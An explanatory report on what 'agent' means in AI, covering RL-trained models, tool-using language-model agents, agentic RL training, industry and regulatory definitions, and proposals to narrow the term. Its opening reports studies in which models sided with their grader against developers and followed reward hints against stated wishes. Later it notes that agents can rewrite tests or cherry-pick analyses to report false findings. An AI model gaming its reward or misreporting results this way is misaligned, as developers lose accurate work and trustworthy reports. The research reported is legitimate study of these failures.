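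Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. As RL continued, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced its reward during training.

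This is better evidence than reward hacking alone, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader. But the trend comes from a single RL run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The method also can't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights.

The models' written reasoning doesn't settle this either. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 reasoned more and more about rewards and oversight during the same RL run. But the rate of successful reward hacking observed in training stayed very low, and the model's written reasoning didn't make its motives clear. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes OpenAI's reading of the transcripts.

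Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. The CoinRun agent seems to be an example, while the late version of o3 seems to have taken its grader into account. This behavior still doesn't meet Turner's strict definition, because breaking a promise to finish a task is different from preferring reward to the task.

### Why stating the goal doesn't close either gap

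A designer might try to avoid these problems by giving the agent its goal as an input. For example, the CoinRun policy could receive the instruction "get the coin" along with the screen image.

An instruction wouldn't correct a faulty reward. If the boat agent had been told to "finish the race" but was still rewarded for hitting targets, it would have learned to respond to that instruction by circling the lagoon. A goal-conditioned agent trained by RL needs a test of success for each goal, and any of those tests can be wrong.

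An instruction also doesn't determine what the policy learns to pursue. If the instruction is always "get the coin" and the coin is always on the right, the policy can earn full reward by moving right and ignoring both the instruction and the coin. Robots trained by imitation can have the same problem. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that vision-language-action models tended to ignore their instructions completely.

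*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how much a robot model's success without specific instructions can depend on the test. When every instruction was replaced with a generic command such as "do something", a modified version of Physical Intelligence's π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on a set of simulated tasks that varied the objects, but in only 5.4% on a set that varied the goal. In the first set, the scene alone was evidently enough to identify the task.

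Training with different instructions in the same scene encourages the policy to use them, but the policy can still learn the wrong rule for how to use them. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6". The model had to ask the user for the unknown values, and its instructions told it to answer once it knew them all. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. But when the user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

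A model that reasons about reward may understand an instruction and still not follow it. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the prompt asked for one type of number, odd or even, but contained a hint that the other type would earn reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the version OpenAI released. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that exploiting the hint went against the developers' wishes.

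## Language models that act through tools

A language model by itself only produces text. To fix a program or book a train, it needs other software, which engineers call the harness, to turn some of its text into actions and report the results to the model. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with this software. The model chooses an action, usually a call to a tool, then reads the result and chooses again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model.

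Voyager and the team that beat Minecraft both worked this way in a game environment. The best-known example outside games is the coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code.

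### Fixing a failing test

Suppose an online shop delivers free on orders of £50 or more. One of its automated tests checks that a £50 order costs nothing to deliver, and the test is failing. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The run might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model one long text, made up of general instructions, a description of each tool and the developer's request. The tools can read a file, edit a file and run a command.
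2. The model writes a tool call to run the tests. The call is just text in a format that the harness recognises.
3. The harness runs the tests and adds their output to the text. The test expected a charge of £0 and got £4.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which writes a call to read the file that works out delivery charges.
5. The file makes delivery free only for orders of *more than* £50. The model writes a call to change this to "£50 or more", and the harness edits the file.
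6. The model calls for the tests again, and this time they all pass.
7. The model writes a short message to the developer explaining the change. The message contains no tool call, so the harness ends the run.

Nobody wrote this sequence in advance. If the output in step 3 had shown that a file was missing, the model could have looked for it instead. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at every step, such as the output of a test, to judge its progress.

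The stopping rule in step 7 is the one in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. OpenAI's software library runs the loop until the model replies without a tool call or calls a special tool for its final output. The model therefore determines when the job is finished, so it could stop after step 5 without checking its work. Many developers also limit the number of turns, which prevents endless runs but not early stops. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* adds that a run can end because the agent has used up its resources or a person has noticed a problem.

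How well an agent works depends partly on its tools. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. One tool accepted file paths relative to the current folder, and the model kept getting them wrong after it had moved to a different folder. The model stopped making this mistake after the engineers changed the tool to require full paths.

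### What the model remembers between steps

The model retains nothing from one call to the next. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, it is a function whose output depends on its training and its current input, so any information newer than its training has to be in that input. The harness therefore resends the request, the earlier tool calls and their results each time it calls the model. In step 6, the model can take its own edit into account only because the edit is in the text it receives. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, calls this record a form of short-term memory.

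The record grows with every step, and a model can accept only a limited amount of text. Longer inputs also take more computation. In a standard network, the attention mechanism compares every part of the text with every other part, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation for attention. On long runs, the harness may have to cut or summarise the older steps. If the summary leaves out an approach that failed, the model may well try it again.

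Some of the agent's work outlasts the run without any special memory. The corrected file will still be there tomorrow, although the model will have no record of correcting it. For other kinds of long-term memory, Willison recommends giving the model extra tools. Van Duijn and colleagues describe MemGPT, which lets a model save and look up notes in this way, and Mem1, which uses RL to train a model to keep a compact summary that never grows. A developer could instead update the model's weights after each new experience, but van Duijn and colleagues consider this too slow for most applications.

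### The same run in reinforcement-learning terms

The run has most of the parts of the RL loop.

| RL term | In the test-fixing run |
|---|---|
| Policy | The model, or the model together with its harness |
| Environment | The shop's files and test program (in other jobs, also websites and people) |
| Observation | The output of the latest tool call |
| Action | A tool call or a message to the developer |
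| Goal | The developer's request, which is part of the prompt |
| Reward | None in use; in training, perhaps 1 if all the tests pass |
| End of the episode | A reply without a tool call, or the limit on turns |

The first row has two answers because the boundary between agent and environment can be drawn in different places. If the agent is just the model, the harness is part of the environment under Sutton and Barto's rule, like the motors of the can-collecting robot. But the developer uses the model and harness as a single product, and under van Duijn and colleagues' formula they are one agent. If somebody replaces the harness and keeps the model, the result is the same agent in a new environment on the first view, but a new agent on the second.

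A language model can also serve as the environment. van Duijn and colleagues describe a single model with three prompts, one for choosing actions, one for working out what happens next and one for assigning rewards. A customer-service agent could practise on simulated customers this way. The agent and its environment would then share weights and differ only in their prompts.

Much as with a goal-conditioned policy, a developer can give the same model a different job by changing the prompt, without retraining it. As with robots, the prompt leaves some requirements unstated, so "Fix the failing test" doesn't rule out deleting the test.

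Reward is usually missing. When the developer uses the agent, no program calculates a return and nothing updates the weights. An exception is a harness that puts a numerical score into the prompt and has the model try to improve on it. The test results reach the model as text, so they are observations. The model changes its behaviour in response to them, but only within the run, like a fixed policy with memory. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that use feedback to adapt their action policy. The coding agent meets this definition if adapting within a run is enough, but not if the change has to last.

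Google's glossary gives both meanings of "agent" in one entry. The first is software that reasons about a user's input to plan and carry out actions for that user. The second, labelled the RL sense, is an agent that uses a policy to maximise expected return. The test-fixing agent fits the first definition while it works for the developer. If it also fits the second, that is because of how it was trained.

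### Training on whole runs

RL has been part of language-model training for years, but at first it hardly resembled the RL of robots and games. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than 500 works, describe the earlier approach as a "degenerate" MDP with only one step. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends as soon as the model has given it. A person's preferences, or another model trained to predict them, supply a single score r(a), and training maximises

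E[r(a)]

There is no later state for the answer to affect, so the model has nothing to plan for.

In what Zhang and colleagues call agentic RL, an episode is a whole run with tools. The model takes many actions, each of which can change what it observes next, and training maximises

E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

This is the expected return from the standard RL loop. The process is a partially observable MDP because the model never observes the whole state. In the shop example, the state includes every file in the project, but the model has read only one of them. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same framework. In its notation, a tool is a function outside the model, and the tool's output at one step becomes the model's observation at the next.

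Zhang and colleagues describe a simple reward scheme in which the agent receives one reward for completing the task, possibly smaller ones for progress along the way, and 0 otherwise. Software is convenient for training because a program can run the tests and calculate the reward without human involvement. The tests a coding agent uses to check its work when deployed can therefore also determine its reward in training.

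One popular training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. The advantage of attempt i, meaning how much better it did than the others, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model tries to fix the delivery test eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes what the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely. DQN and π∗0.6 both needed a network to estimate values, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

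This method is crude in that, as Cui and colleagues note, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage. If one successful attempt included a pointless look at the shop's logo, training would encourage that as strongly as the edit that solved the problem. With enough attempts, pointless steps should appear about as often in failures as in successes, and their effects should roughly cancel out. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from them. XLand's designers chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the same reason.

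Agentic RL brings the two traditions back together. A language model trained this way is a policy trained to maximise expected return, as DQN was, and it takes its goal as an input, as the robot arms did. Like π∗0.6, it learns first by imitation, in this case of human writing, and then from reward. The reward can also be wrong in familiar ways. For example, a model that learned to rewrite the tests would score as well as one that fixed the program.

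The older categories don't fit perfectly, though. Zhang and colleagues divide the model's actions into text, which doesn't alter the environment, and structured actions such as tool calls, which can. This division works when the environment is a folder of files, but if the environment includes people, a message can be the most consequential action in the run. For example, if the model asks the developer for a password, she may provide it.

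A language model can be an agent in the broad sense without RL on whole runs. Voyager explored Minecraft using a model whose weights never changed, because the harness and the prompts were enough to make it act. RL on whole runs can make a model much better at using tools, but Zhang and colleagues go too far, as a general account, when they present RL as what turns a language model from a "passive" generator of text into an autonomous decision-maker.

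### Four working definitions

People who build these systems seldom define an agent by its training. Four of their definitions have been especially influential.

Anthropic uses "agentic systems" to cover everything from scripted systems to independent ones, and divides them into workflows and agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path through the model calls and tools in advance. Agents are "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

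LangChain, a company that makes tools for building such systems, calls a system an agent if it relies on a language model to "decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which the program's steps run. LangChain's *What is an agent?* acknowledges that this includes a simple system in which a model only chooses between two paths, which isn't what most people imagine, but the company kept the definition. Ou (2026), writing for LangChain in *What is an AI agent?*, repeats it almost word for word.

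OpenAI's guide defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". It adds that the model must manage the steps of the task, recognise when the task is complete and choose its own tools. It excludes simple chatbots and models that answer only once.

The software developer Simon Willison collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter and settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He explains the goal as a stopping condition, which keeps the loop from being infinite. A language model that watched a server indefinitely would therefore not quite fit, even though it had a goal, unless each check counted as a separate run. Willison does not require that a user set the goal, because one model can set goals for another.

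To compare the definitions, consider five systems that a developer might use on the failing test:

- **A single prompt.** She pastes in the code and asks what is wrong, and the model answers once.
- **A fixed pipeline.** A program runs the test, has the model write a diagnosis, has it turn the diagnosis into a correction, and applies the correction.
- **A router.** The model reads the error and chooses which of two fixed pipelines to start.
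- **A chatbot with search.** The model can look things up on the web before it answers her question.
- **A coding agent.** This is the system in the example above.

Some verdicts in the table come directly from the organizations that wrote the definitions. Anthropic classes both the pipeline and the router as workflows, LangChain counts the router as an agent, and OpenAI excludes the single prompt. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions, and a few of those are debatable.

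| System | Anthropic | LangChain | OpenAI | Willison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Fixed pipeline | No: a workflow | No | No | No |
| Router | No: a workflow | Yes, to a small degree | Probably | No: there is no loop |
| Chatbot with search | Yes, if the model directs the search | Yes, to a small degree | Doubtful | Yes, if it can search repeatedly |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

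All four definitions agree about the coding agent and the single prompt. The chatbot is harder to classify because "with search" can describe two designs. In one, the program searches for the user's exact words before every reply, which is a short pipeline. In the other, the model decides whether to search, reads the results and perhaps searches again. A user might not be able to tell which design the chatbot uses.

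OpenAI's classification of the chatbot is doubtful because its guide uses "agent" more loosely in its examples than in its definition. The guide excludes simple chatbots, but its first code example creates a "Weather agent" that talks to users about the weather and has one tool, for looking up the weather. Another example is a "triage agent" that works as a router, passing each customer to the right department.

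The word "independently" can mean either that nobody has to help the system or that the model, rather than a script, chooses the next step. The fixed pipeline is independent only in the first sense. Once started, it may well accomplish the task on the developer's behalf without her help, so it satisfies OpenAI's one-sentence definition, and only the further requirement that the model control the steps excludes it. A coding agent that has to ask permission before every command still counts as an agent under Anthropic's, LangChain's and Willison's definitions, although it is independent only in the second sense.

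The definitions would also conflict if the pipeline returned to the diagnosis whenever the test failed and stopped once it passed. The system would then run tools in a loop to achieve a goal, which fits Willison's definition but not his explanation of it, in which the model requests the tools. Anthropic would still call it a workflow, because the programmer designed the loop.

LangChain avoids some of these disputes by treating agency as a matter of degree. Ou describes six levels, from ordinary code to a fully autonomous agent. A system's level depends on whether the model or the programmer decides the output of each step, which step comes next and which steps are available. LangChain's original article puts a system that loops until it decides to stop on the second-highest level, called a state machine. The test-fixing agent would be on this level. The highest level is for systems that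 build their own tools and remember them, as Voyager did.

Organisations don't always keep to their own definitions. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* gives another of the company's definitions, in which an agent can "plan, decide, and act independently to achieve a goal" within limits that people set. When Anthropic studied how its customers use agents, it counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions. It used this broader definition because it could observe individual tool calls but often not the program that produced them. A fixed pipeline that calls tools could therefore be an agent in Anthropic's statistics and a workflow in its engineering advice.

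### When to let the model choose

Anthropic advises developers to use the simplest system that works. Workflows are more predictable, and agents suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps the solution will take. Agents also cost more, and their errors can compound. If each step had a 99% chance of being right and the agent could never repair a mistake, a 100-step run would succeed only about 37% of the time. Feedback from the environment matters because it gives the agent a chance to notice and repair its mistakes.

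Statistical research shows another drawback of flexibility. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four coding agents simulated data in which nothing had any real effect, and asked each for a compelling finding. A valid test chosen in advance would give a statistically significant result about 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. They had looked at the data, tried several analyses and picked one partly because of its result, as human researchers sometimes do.

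A researcher could prevent this by specifying the whole analysis beforehand, which would turn the agent into something close to a workflow. Gunsilius and colleagues object that this would remove the flexibility that makes coding agents useful. Instead, they rerun the agent on parts of the data to estimate how much its choice of analysis depends on a favourable result. They then correct the reported significance, which in simulations reduced the rate of false findings to close to 5%. The method relies on restarting the agent with no memory of the data, which a researcher couldn't do with a human colleague.

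### How long and how independently agents work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure of how long a task an agent can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

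*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

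The trend is more certain than the individual figures. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if the estimates of human working time were all off by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be about 17 hours or about 92.

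An agent with a time horizon of a week fails half the time on tasks that would take a person a week. The week measures how difficult the tasks are, and the agent may finish them much faster.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works in each turn, from when it starts on a request until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In early 2026, half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. Only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. These were ordinary sessions with a person present. Some agents run far longer, such as the team that beat Minecraft.

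People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. On difficult tasks, Claude Code paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Across the wider range of agents built by Anthropic's customers, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way.

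Later products need less attention from the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that run agents in the background, start them on a schedule, or run several in separate copies of a project. At the most autonomous level, a coordinating program works through a list of jobs, and a person steps in only when something fails.

How much an agent can do alone still depends heavily on the kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. METR's November tests included designing new evaluations of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the models'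 designs useful. Training may partly explain these results. RL works best when a program can check the answer, as it can with a delivery charge, but nobody has written a program that can check whether an evaluation is worth running.

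## Why the word now says so little, and proposals to narrow it

Of two papers with "agents" in their titles at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, one connected several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other used RL to train agents for open-ended tasks such as hide and seek and finding treasure. Bent uses this pair to argue that the term has become too diluted to be useful. A reader can't tell from the word alone whether a system learns from reward, whether it follows instructions, or whether it changes anything outside itself. On this view, "agent" has become a "noise" term, as Wooldridge and Jennings feared in 1995.

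### How the word came to cover so much

"Agent" already had several meanings before AI researchers adopted it. Chemists use it for a substance that causes a reaction, and economists for anyone who makes decisions. AI researchers then added conditions to suit their own work. In the 1980s and 1990s, some required agents to be mobile, others required them to be benevolent, and others required that they never knowingly communicate false information. RL researchers reserved the word for learners. People who simulate crowds and markets use it for each simulated individual, but Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?* points out that the older systems of this kind are entirely unintelligent. Each group understands its own usage well enough, but confusion arises when the groups read one another's papers.

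*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) suggests asking which established agent architecture a new "agentic" system actually uses. One is the belief-desire-intention design, in which an agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, chooses intentions, and keeps each one until it achieves it, finds it impossible or has something more important to do. This rule was one answer to Wooldridge's problem of when to drop a plan. A coding agent may behave much the same way even if no component of its harness holds intentions or decides when to abandon them.

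The adjective "agentic" adds another ambiguity. Many writers treat it as a matter of degree, so that a coding agent is more agentic than a router. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats "AI agent" and "agentic AI" as separate classes. An AI agent is a model with tools that works through a chain of tasks, while agentic AI is a network of agents under an orchestrator, with long-term objectives "entirely independent of human prompting". Under this definition, a single coding agent isn't agentic AI, even though many writers would call it highly agentic. Benthall and Clark doubt that the number of agents matters much. They compare dividing a job among several model calls to dividing a program into subroutines, which may make the program run better but doesn't give it new motives or responsibilities.

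Philosophers use the related word "agency" more strictly. According to *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), they are concerned with intentional action and how an agent's mental states cause what it does. Bent avoids this debate by using "agenticness", a term researchers at OpenAI defined in 2023, for the degree to which a system has agent-like features, whether or not it intends anything.

### Agent washing

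Companies also gain by calling their products agents. Gartner (2025), a business research firm, calls it "agent washing" when companies rebrand existing products that lack substantial agentic capabilities, such as chatbots, AI assistants and software that automates routine office work. In a press release that June, it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were "real". The release doesn't list the 130 or explain how Gartner identified them, so the figure is hard to treat as more than an informed impression. The figure also depends on how an agent is defined. LangChain's definition, which covers a model that only chooses between two paths, would presumably include many more vendors.

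In a second release that August, Gartner (2025) used "agentwashing" for something slightly different, the common misconception that assistants are agents. Gartner says assistants depend on human input, while agents can carry out complex tasks from start to finish. Customers who can't see how a chatbot works can sincerely mistake it for an agent, whereas a vendor who rebrands one knows what it does.

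The two releases also show how much a forecast can depend on its label. In June, Gartner predicted that 33% of enterprise software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. In August, it predicted that 40% would have "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Both predictions could be right if the second category is much broader, but neither release defines its category precisely enough to check. In Gartner's best case, agentic AI brings in more than $450 billion of software revenue in 2035, so vendors have a strong reason to make sure their products count as agentic.

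### What regulators mean by an agent

Governments can't rely on the market's usage, but they have been reluctant to replace it. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), this appeared to be the only formal framework devoted to agentic AI. The framework states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent" and lists common features instead. Agents usually have some ability to plan and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal set by the user. IMDA acknowledges that other agents run on fixed rules or other kinds of neural network, but its guidance concentrates on those built on language models. It updated the framework on 20 May 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework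 for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version responds to industry comments and covers topics such as agents supplied by other companies.

IMDA's most useful contribution is to distinguish an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent may do, including whether it can only read a database or also change it. Autonomy is how much the agent decides for itself when and how to act, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people supervise it. Suppose one customer-service agent can issue refunds of any size but needs a person to approve each one, while another answers questions from a read-only database without supervision. The first has a larger action-space but less autonomy. A manager who knows only that both are agents can't tell which needs tighter controls.

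The European Union's AI Act avoids the term "AI agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes this as deliberate. The Act regulates AI systems in general, and a legal category for one type of design would need updating whenever designs changed. But in November 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the Commission's first comments had left people asking whether agents always qualify as AI systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, an EU lawmaker, warned that the Act's definition might not capture what agents do autonomously.

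By May 2026, the European Commission had addressed whether the AI Act covers agents in its list of frequently asked questions. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the Act fully covers agents, even though the term has no legal definition. ("AI brokers" is presumably a mistranslation of "AI agents".) ECIJA's explanation is a little less firm than its title, since it states that agents *can* qualify as AI systems because they *typically* contain a general-purpose model and some kind of interface.

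The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* acknowledges that people use "AI agent" inconsistently, but says there is broad agreement on a minimum. An agent must be able to take in and process input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment. This is close to Russell and Norvig's 1995 definition.

Banks, insurers and other regulated companies may want a stricter test. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses a definition that requires agentic AI to work out and execute a sequence of actions on its own, and requires those actions to change the state of other systems. The second condition, which excludes conversational assistants, is there because an error that changes a record can spread to every later decision based on that record.

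The table applies the three definitions to a thermostat, a chatbot that can search the web several times before it answers, and a coding agent. The verdicts are based on the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Thermostat | Chatbot with repeated search | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Meets the minimum | Meets the minimum | Meets the minimum |
| IMDA | No: it doesn't plan | Yes: web search is one of IMDA's examples of an action | Yes |
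| *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* | No | No: it only reads | Yes |

A company required to keep a register of its agents would therefore list the chatbot under IMDA's description but not under the stricter one. The coding agent is easy to classify here, as it was under the definitions from Anthropic, LangChain, OpenAI and Willison.

### What the confusion costs

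The lack of a shared definition causes the clearest problems in evaluation. Bent names three benchmarks, AgentBench, τ-bench and SmartPlay, that test supposed components of agency without fully defining an agent. SmartPlay tests language models on games, while τ-bench tests how they deal with tools and users, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong. DQN couldn't attempt τ-bench at all, because it can't process language. Saying that one agent is better than another therefore means little without naming the test, and even then the claim applies only to what the test's makers took an agent to be.

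Surveys of adoption have a similar weakness. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the accounting firm KPMG in which the share of organisations that had deployed agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the third. Some of this growth was surely real, since coding agents spread quickly that year. But if companies also started calling their existing chatbots agents, a survey based on self-reports would count those chatbots as newly deployed agents.

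The word also affects what evidence researchers find. Raji and Bashir began their review of agentic AI governance with more than 3,000 papers, which they narrowed to about 995 on AI governance. They then removed 552 on physical devices such as driverless vehicles and drones, and another 389 on other kinds of AI. After further exclusions, 21 peer-reviewed articles remained. The resulting literature on "agentic AI" leaves out many of the machines that Russell and Norvig had in mind, although it is reasonable to treat software separately because the rules for a drone differ from those for a chatbot. Benthall and Clark accept this consequence. They define agentic AI as a way of delivering software that takes several steps within a company's business processes. A robot that explored the deep sea alone, looking for unknown animals, would be "extremely cool" but not agentic AI in their sense.

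The harm to policy is less well documented. Bent worries that officials will adopt obsolete or incomplete definitions, and gives the example of two terms from a nonprofit group: "agenticity", for how capably a system pursues complex goals without much supervision, and "agentiality", for how far a user has authorised it to act as a representative. These definitions have already appeared in a public-policy article, but Richard Whitt, who had proposed them, co-wrote it. The European case suggests that a law doesn't need the word if it defines a broader category that includes agents. A rule that names agents is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide whether it covers a fixed pipeline or a chatbot.

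### Arguments against a new definition

Willison collected definitions of "agent", which a Gemini model sorted into 13 groups. Willison holds that by September 2025, however, developers who build with language models could mostly assume that the word meant a model running tools in a loop. Business people still often mean a replacement for an employee, which Willison calls science fiction because software can't take responsibility for its decisions. Willison particularly blames OpenAI for the confusion, since its chief executive describes agents as systems that do work independently, its product "ChatGPT agent" operates a web browser, and its software library for developers follows the tools-in-a-loop pattern.

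This is compatible with much of what Bent says. A word can be precise within one field and still confuse people who read across several. Willison's developers and the NeurIPS researchers who trained RL agents could each use "agent" consistently yet mean different things by it.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, has defended looser usage. In a 2024 post that Bent quotes, Ng described a "gray zone" between prompting a model once, which clearly isn't an agent, and clear cases of agents, which plan, use tools and work through many steps. He argued that calling systems more or less "agentic" avoids a pointless quarrel about where in this zone agents begin. Bent replies that the term is now so broad that it hinders scientific discussion, but also proposes a graded scale. The main problem with "agentic" is that it suggests a single scale. Two people could reasonably disagree about which of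 the two customer-service agents was more agentic if one was thinking of permissions and the other of supervision.

In Interconnects' *The AI agent spectrum*, Nathan Lambert agrees that the word covers too much but blames "the obsession with all agents being viewed through the lens of reinforcement learning". RL once had a monopoly on the idea of an agent, while for language models it is just one way to improve performance. Lambert sets out six steps of increasing complexity:

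1. one language model with one tool, such as search;
2. one model with several tools;
3. several models that work together in a single pass;
4. a loop of model calls;
5. general control of a screen, keyboard or command line;
6. future systems that aren't tied to a single computer.

Writing before 2025, Lambert expected that people would soon stop using "agent" for the simplest of these systems. They would then keep shifting the word to more capable systems as each ability became ordinary.

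Lambert also suggests four questions to ask about any agent: how long it runs and plans ahead, what counts as success, what information passes in and out, and whether it deals with other agents. For an assistant told to "clean my email inbox", the information is easy to specify, but success is much harder to define because deleting every email would also clean the inbox. These questions are helpful, but Lambert adapted them from an earlier framework for regulating RL systems, replacing "reward" with the looser term "utility". The RL view of agents may be too narrow, but Lambert, who criticizes it, still finds it hard to describe an agent without it.

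A more radical proposal is to abandon the idea of an agent. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that general intelligence may emerge from interaction and self-organisation rather than from deliberately building agent-like entities. In the paper's network analysis of the research literature, critiques of the agent paradigm were more central than the founding concept. But the proposal is about what to build, and it doesn't help a buyer, a regulator or a benchmark maker describe existing systems.

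### Bent's three requirements and five scales

Bent's remedy has two parts. A system has to meet three requirements to be an agent at all:

- **Environmental impact.** Its actions must change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and observable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour.** It must pursue objectives, its own or somebody else's, through planning and action over several steps. The goals should adapt to the environment.
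- **State awareness.** It must maintain and update some representation of the environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

A system that passes then gets a rating on five scales, each with threshold, intermediate and advanced levels. Bent illustrates the range with examples from both ends.

| Scale | Threshold | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | A factory arm picks up specified parts from set locations | A household robot chooses the right utensils for each recipe |
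| Goal complexity | A stock-control system rearranges a warehouse section as inventory changes | A teaching system turns "develop critical thinking skills" into concrete plans for a student |
| Temporal coherence | A smart home remembers recent temperature settings | A research system recalls an approach that failed months ago |
| Learning and adaptation | A document classifier gets periodic retraining | A traffic system keeps learning and applies lessons from one district to another |
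| Autonomy | A trading program falls back on preset rules when the market is unusually volatile | A factory controller finds its own way round a new combination of breakdowns |

Bent rated a standard robot vacuum on these scales but not DQN or a coding agent. The table below adds ratings for those two, based on Bent's descriptions. Bent treats the vacuum as an agent, so it presumably meets all three requirements.

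| | DQN playing Breakout | Robot vacuum | Coding agent fixing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | Yes, until the game restarts | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Doubtful: one fixed target and no planning | Yes | Yes |
| State awareness | Barely: the last four frames | Yes: it stores a map | Yes, during the run |
| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Threshold | Intermediate or advanced |
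| Goal complexity | Threshold at most | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Temporal coherence | Threshold at most | Intermediate | Threshold, or higher if it keeps notes |
| Learning and adaptation | Intermediate in training, none afterwards | Its weakest point: it can't improve with experience | Threshold at most: it adapts only within the run |
| Autonomy | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate |

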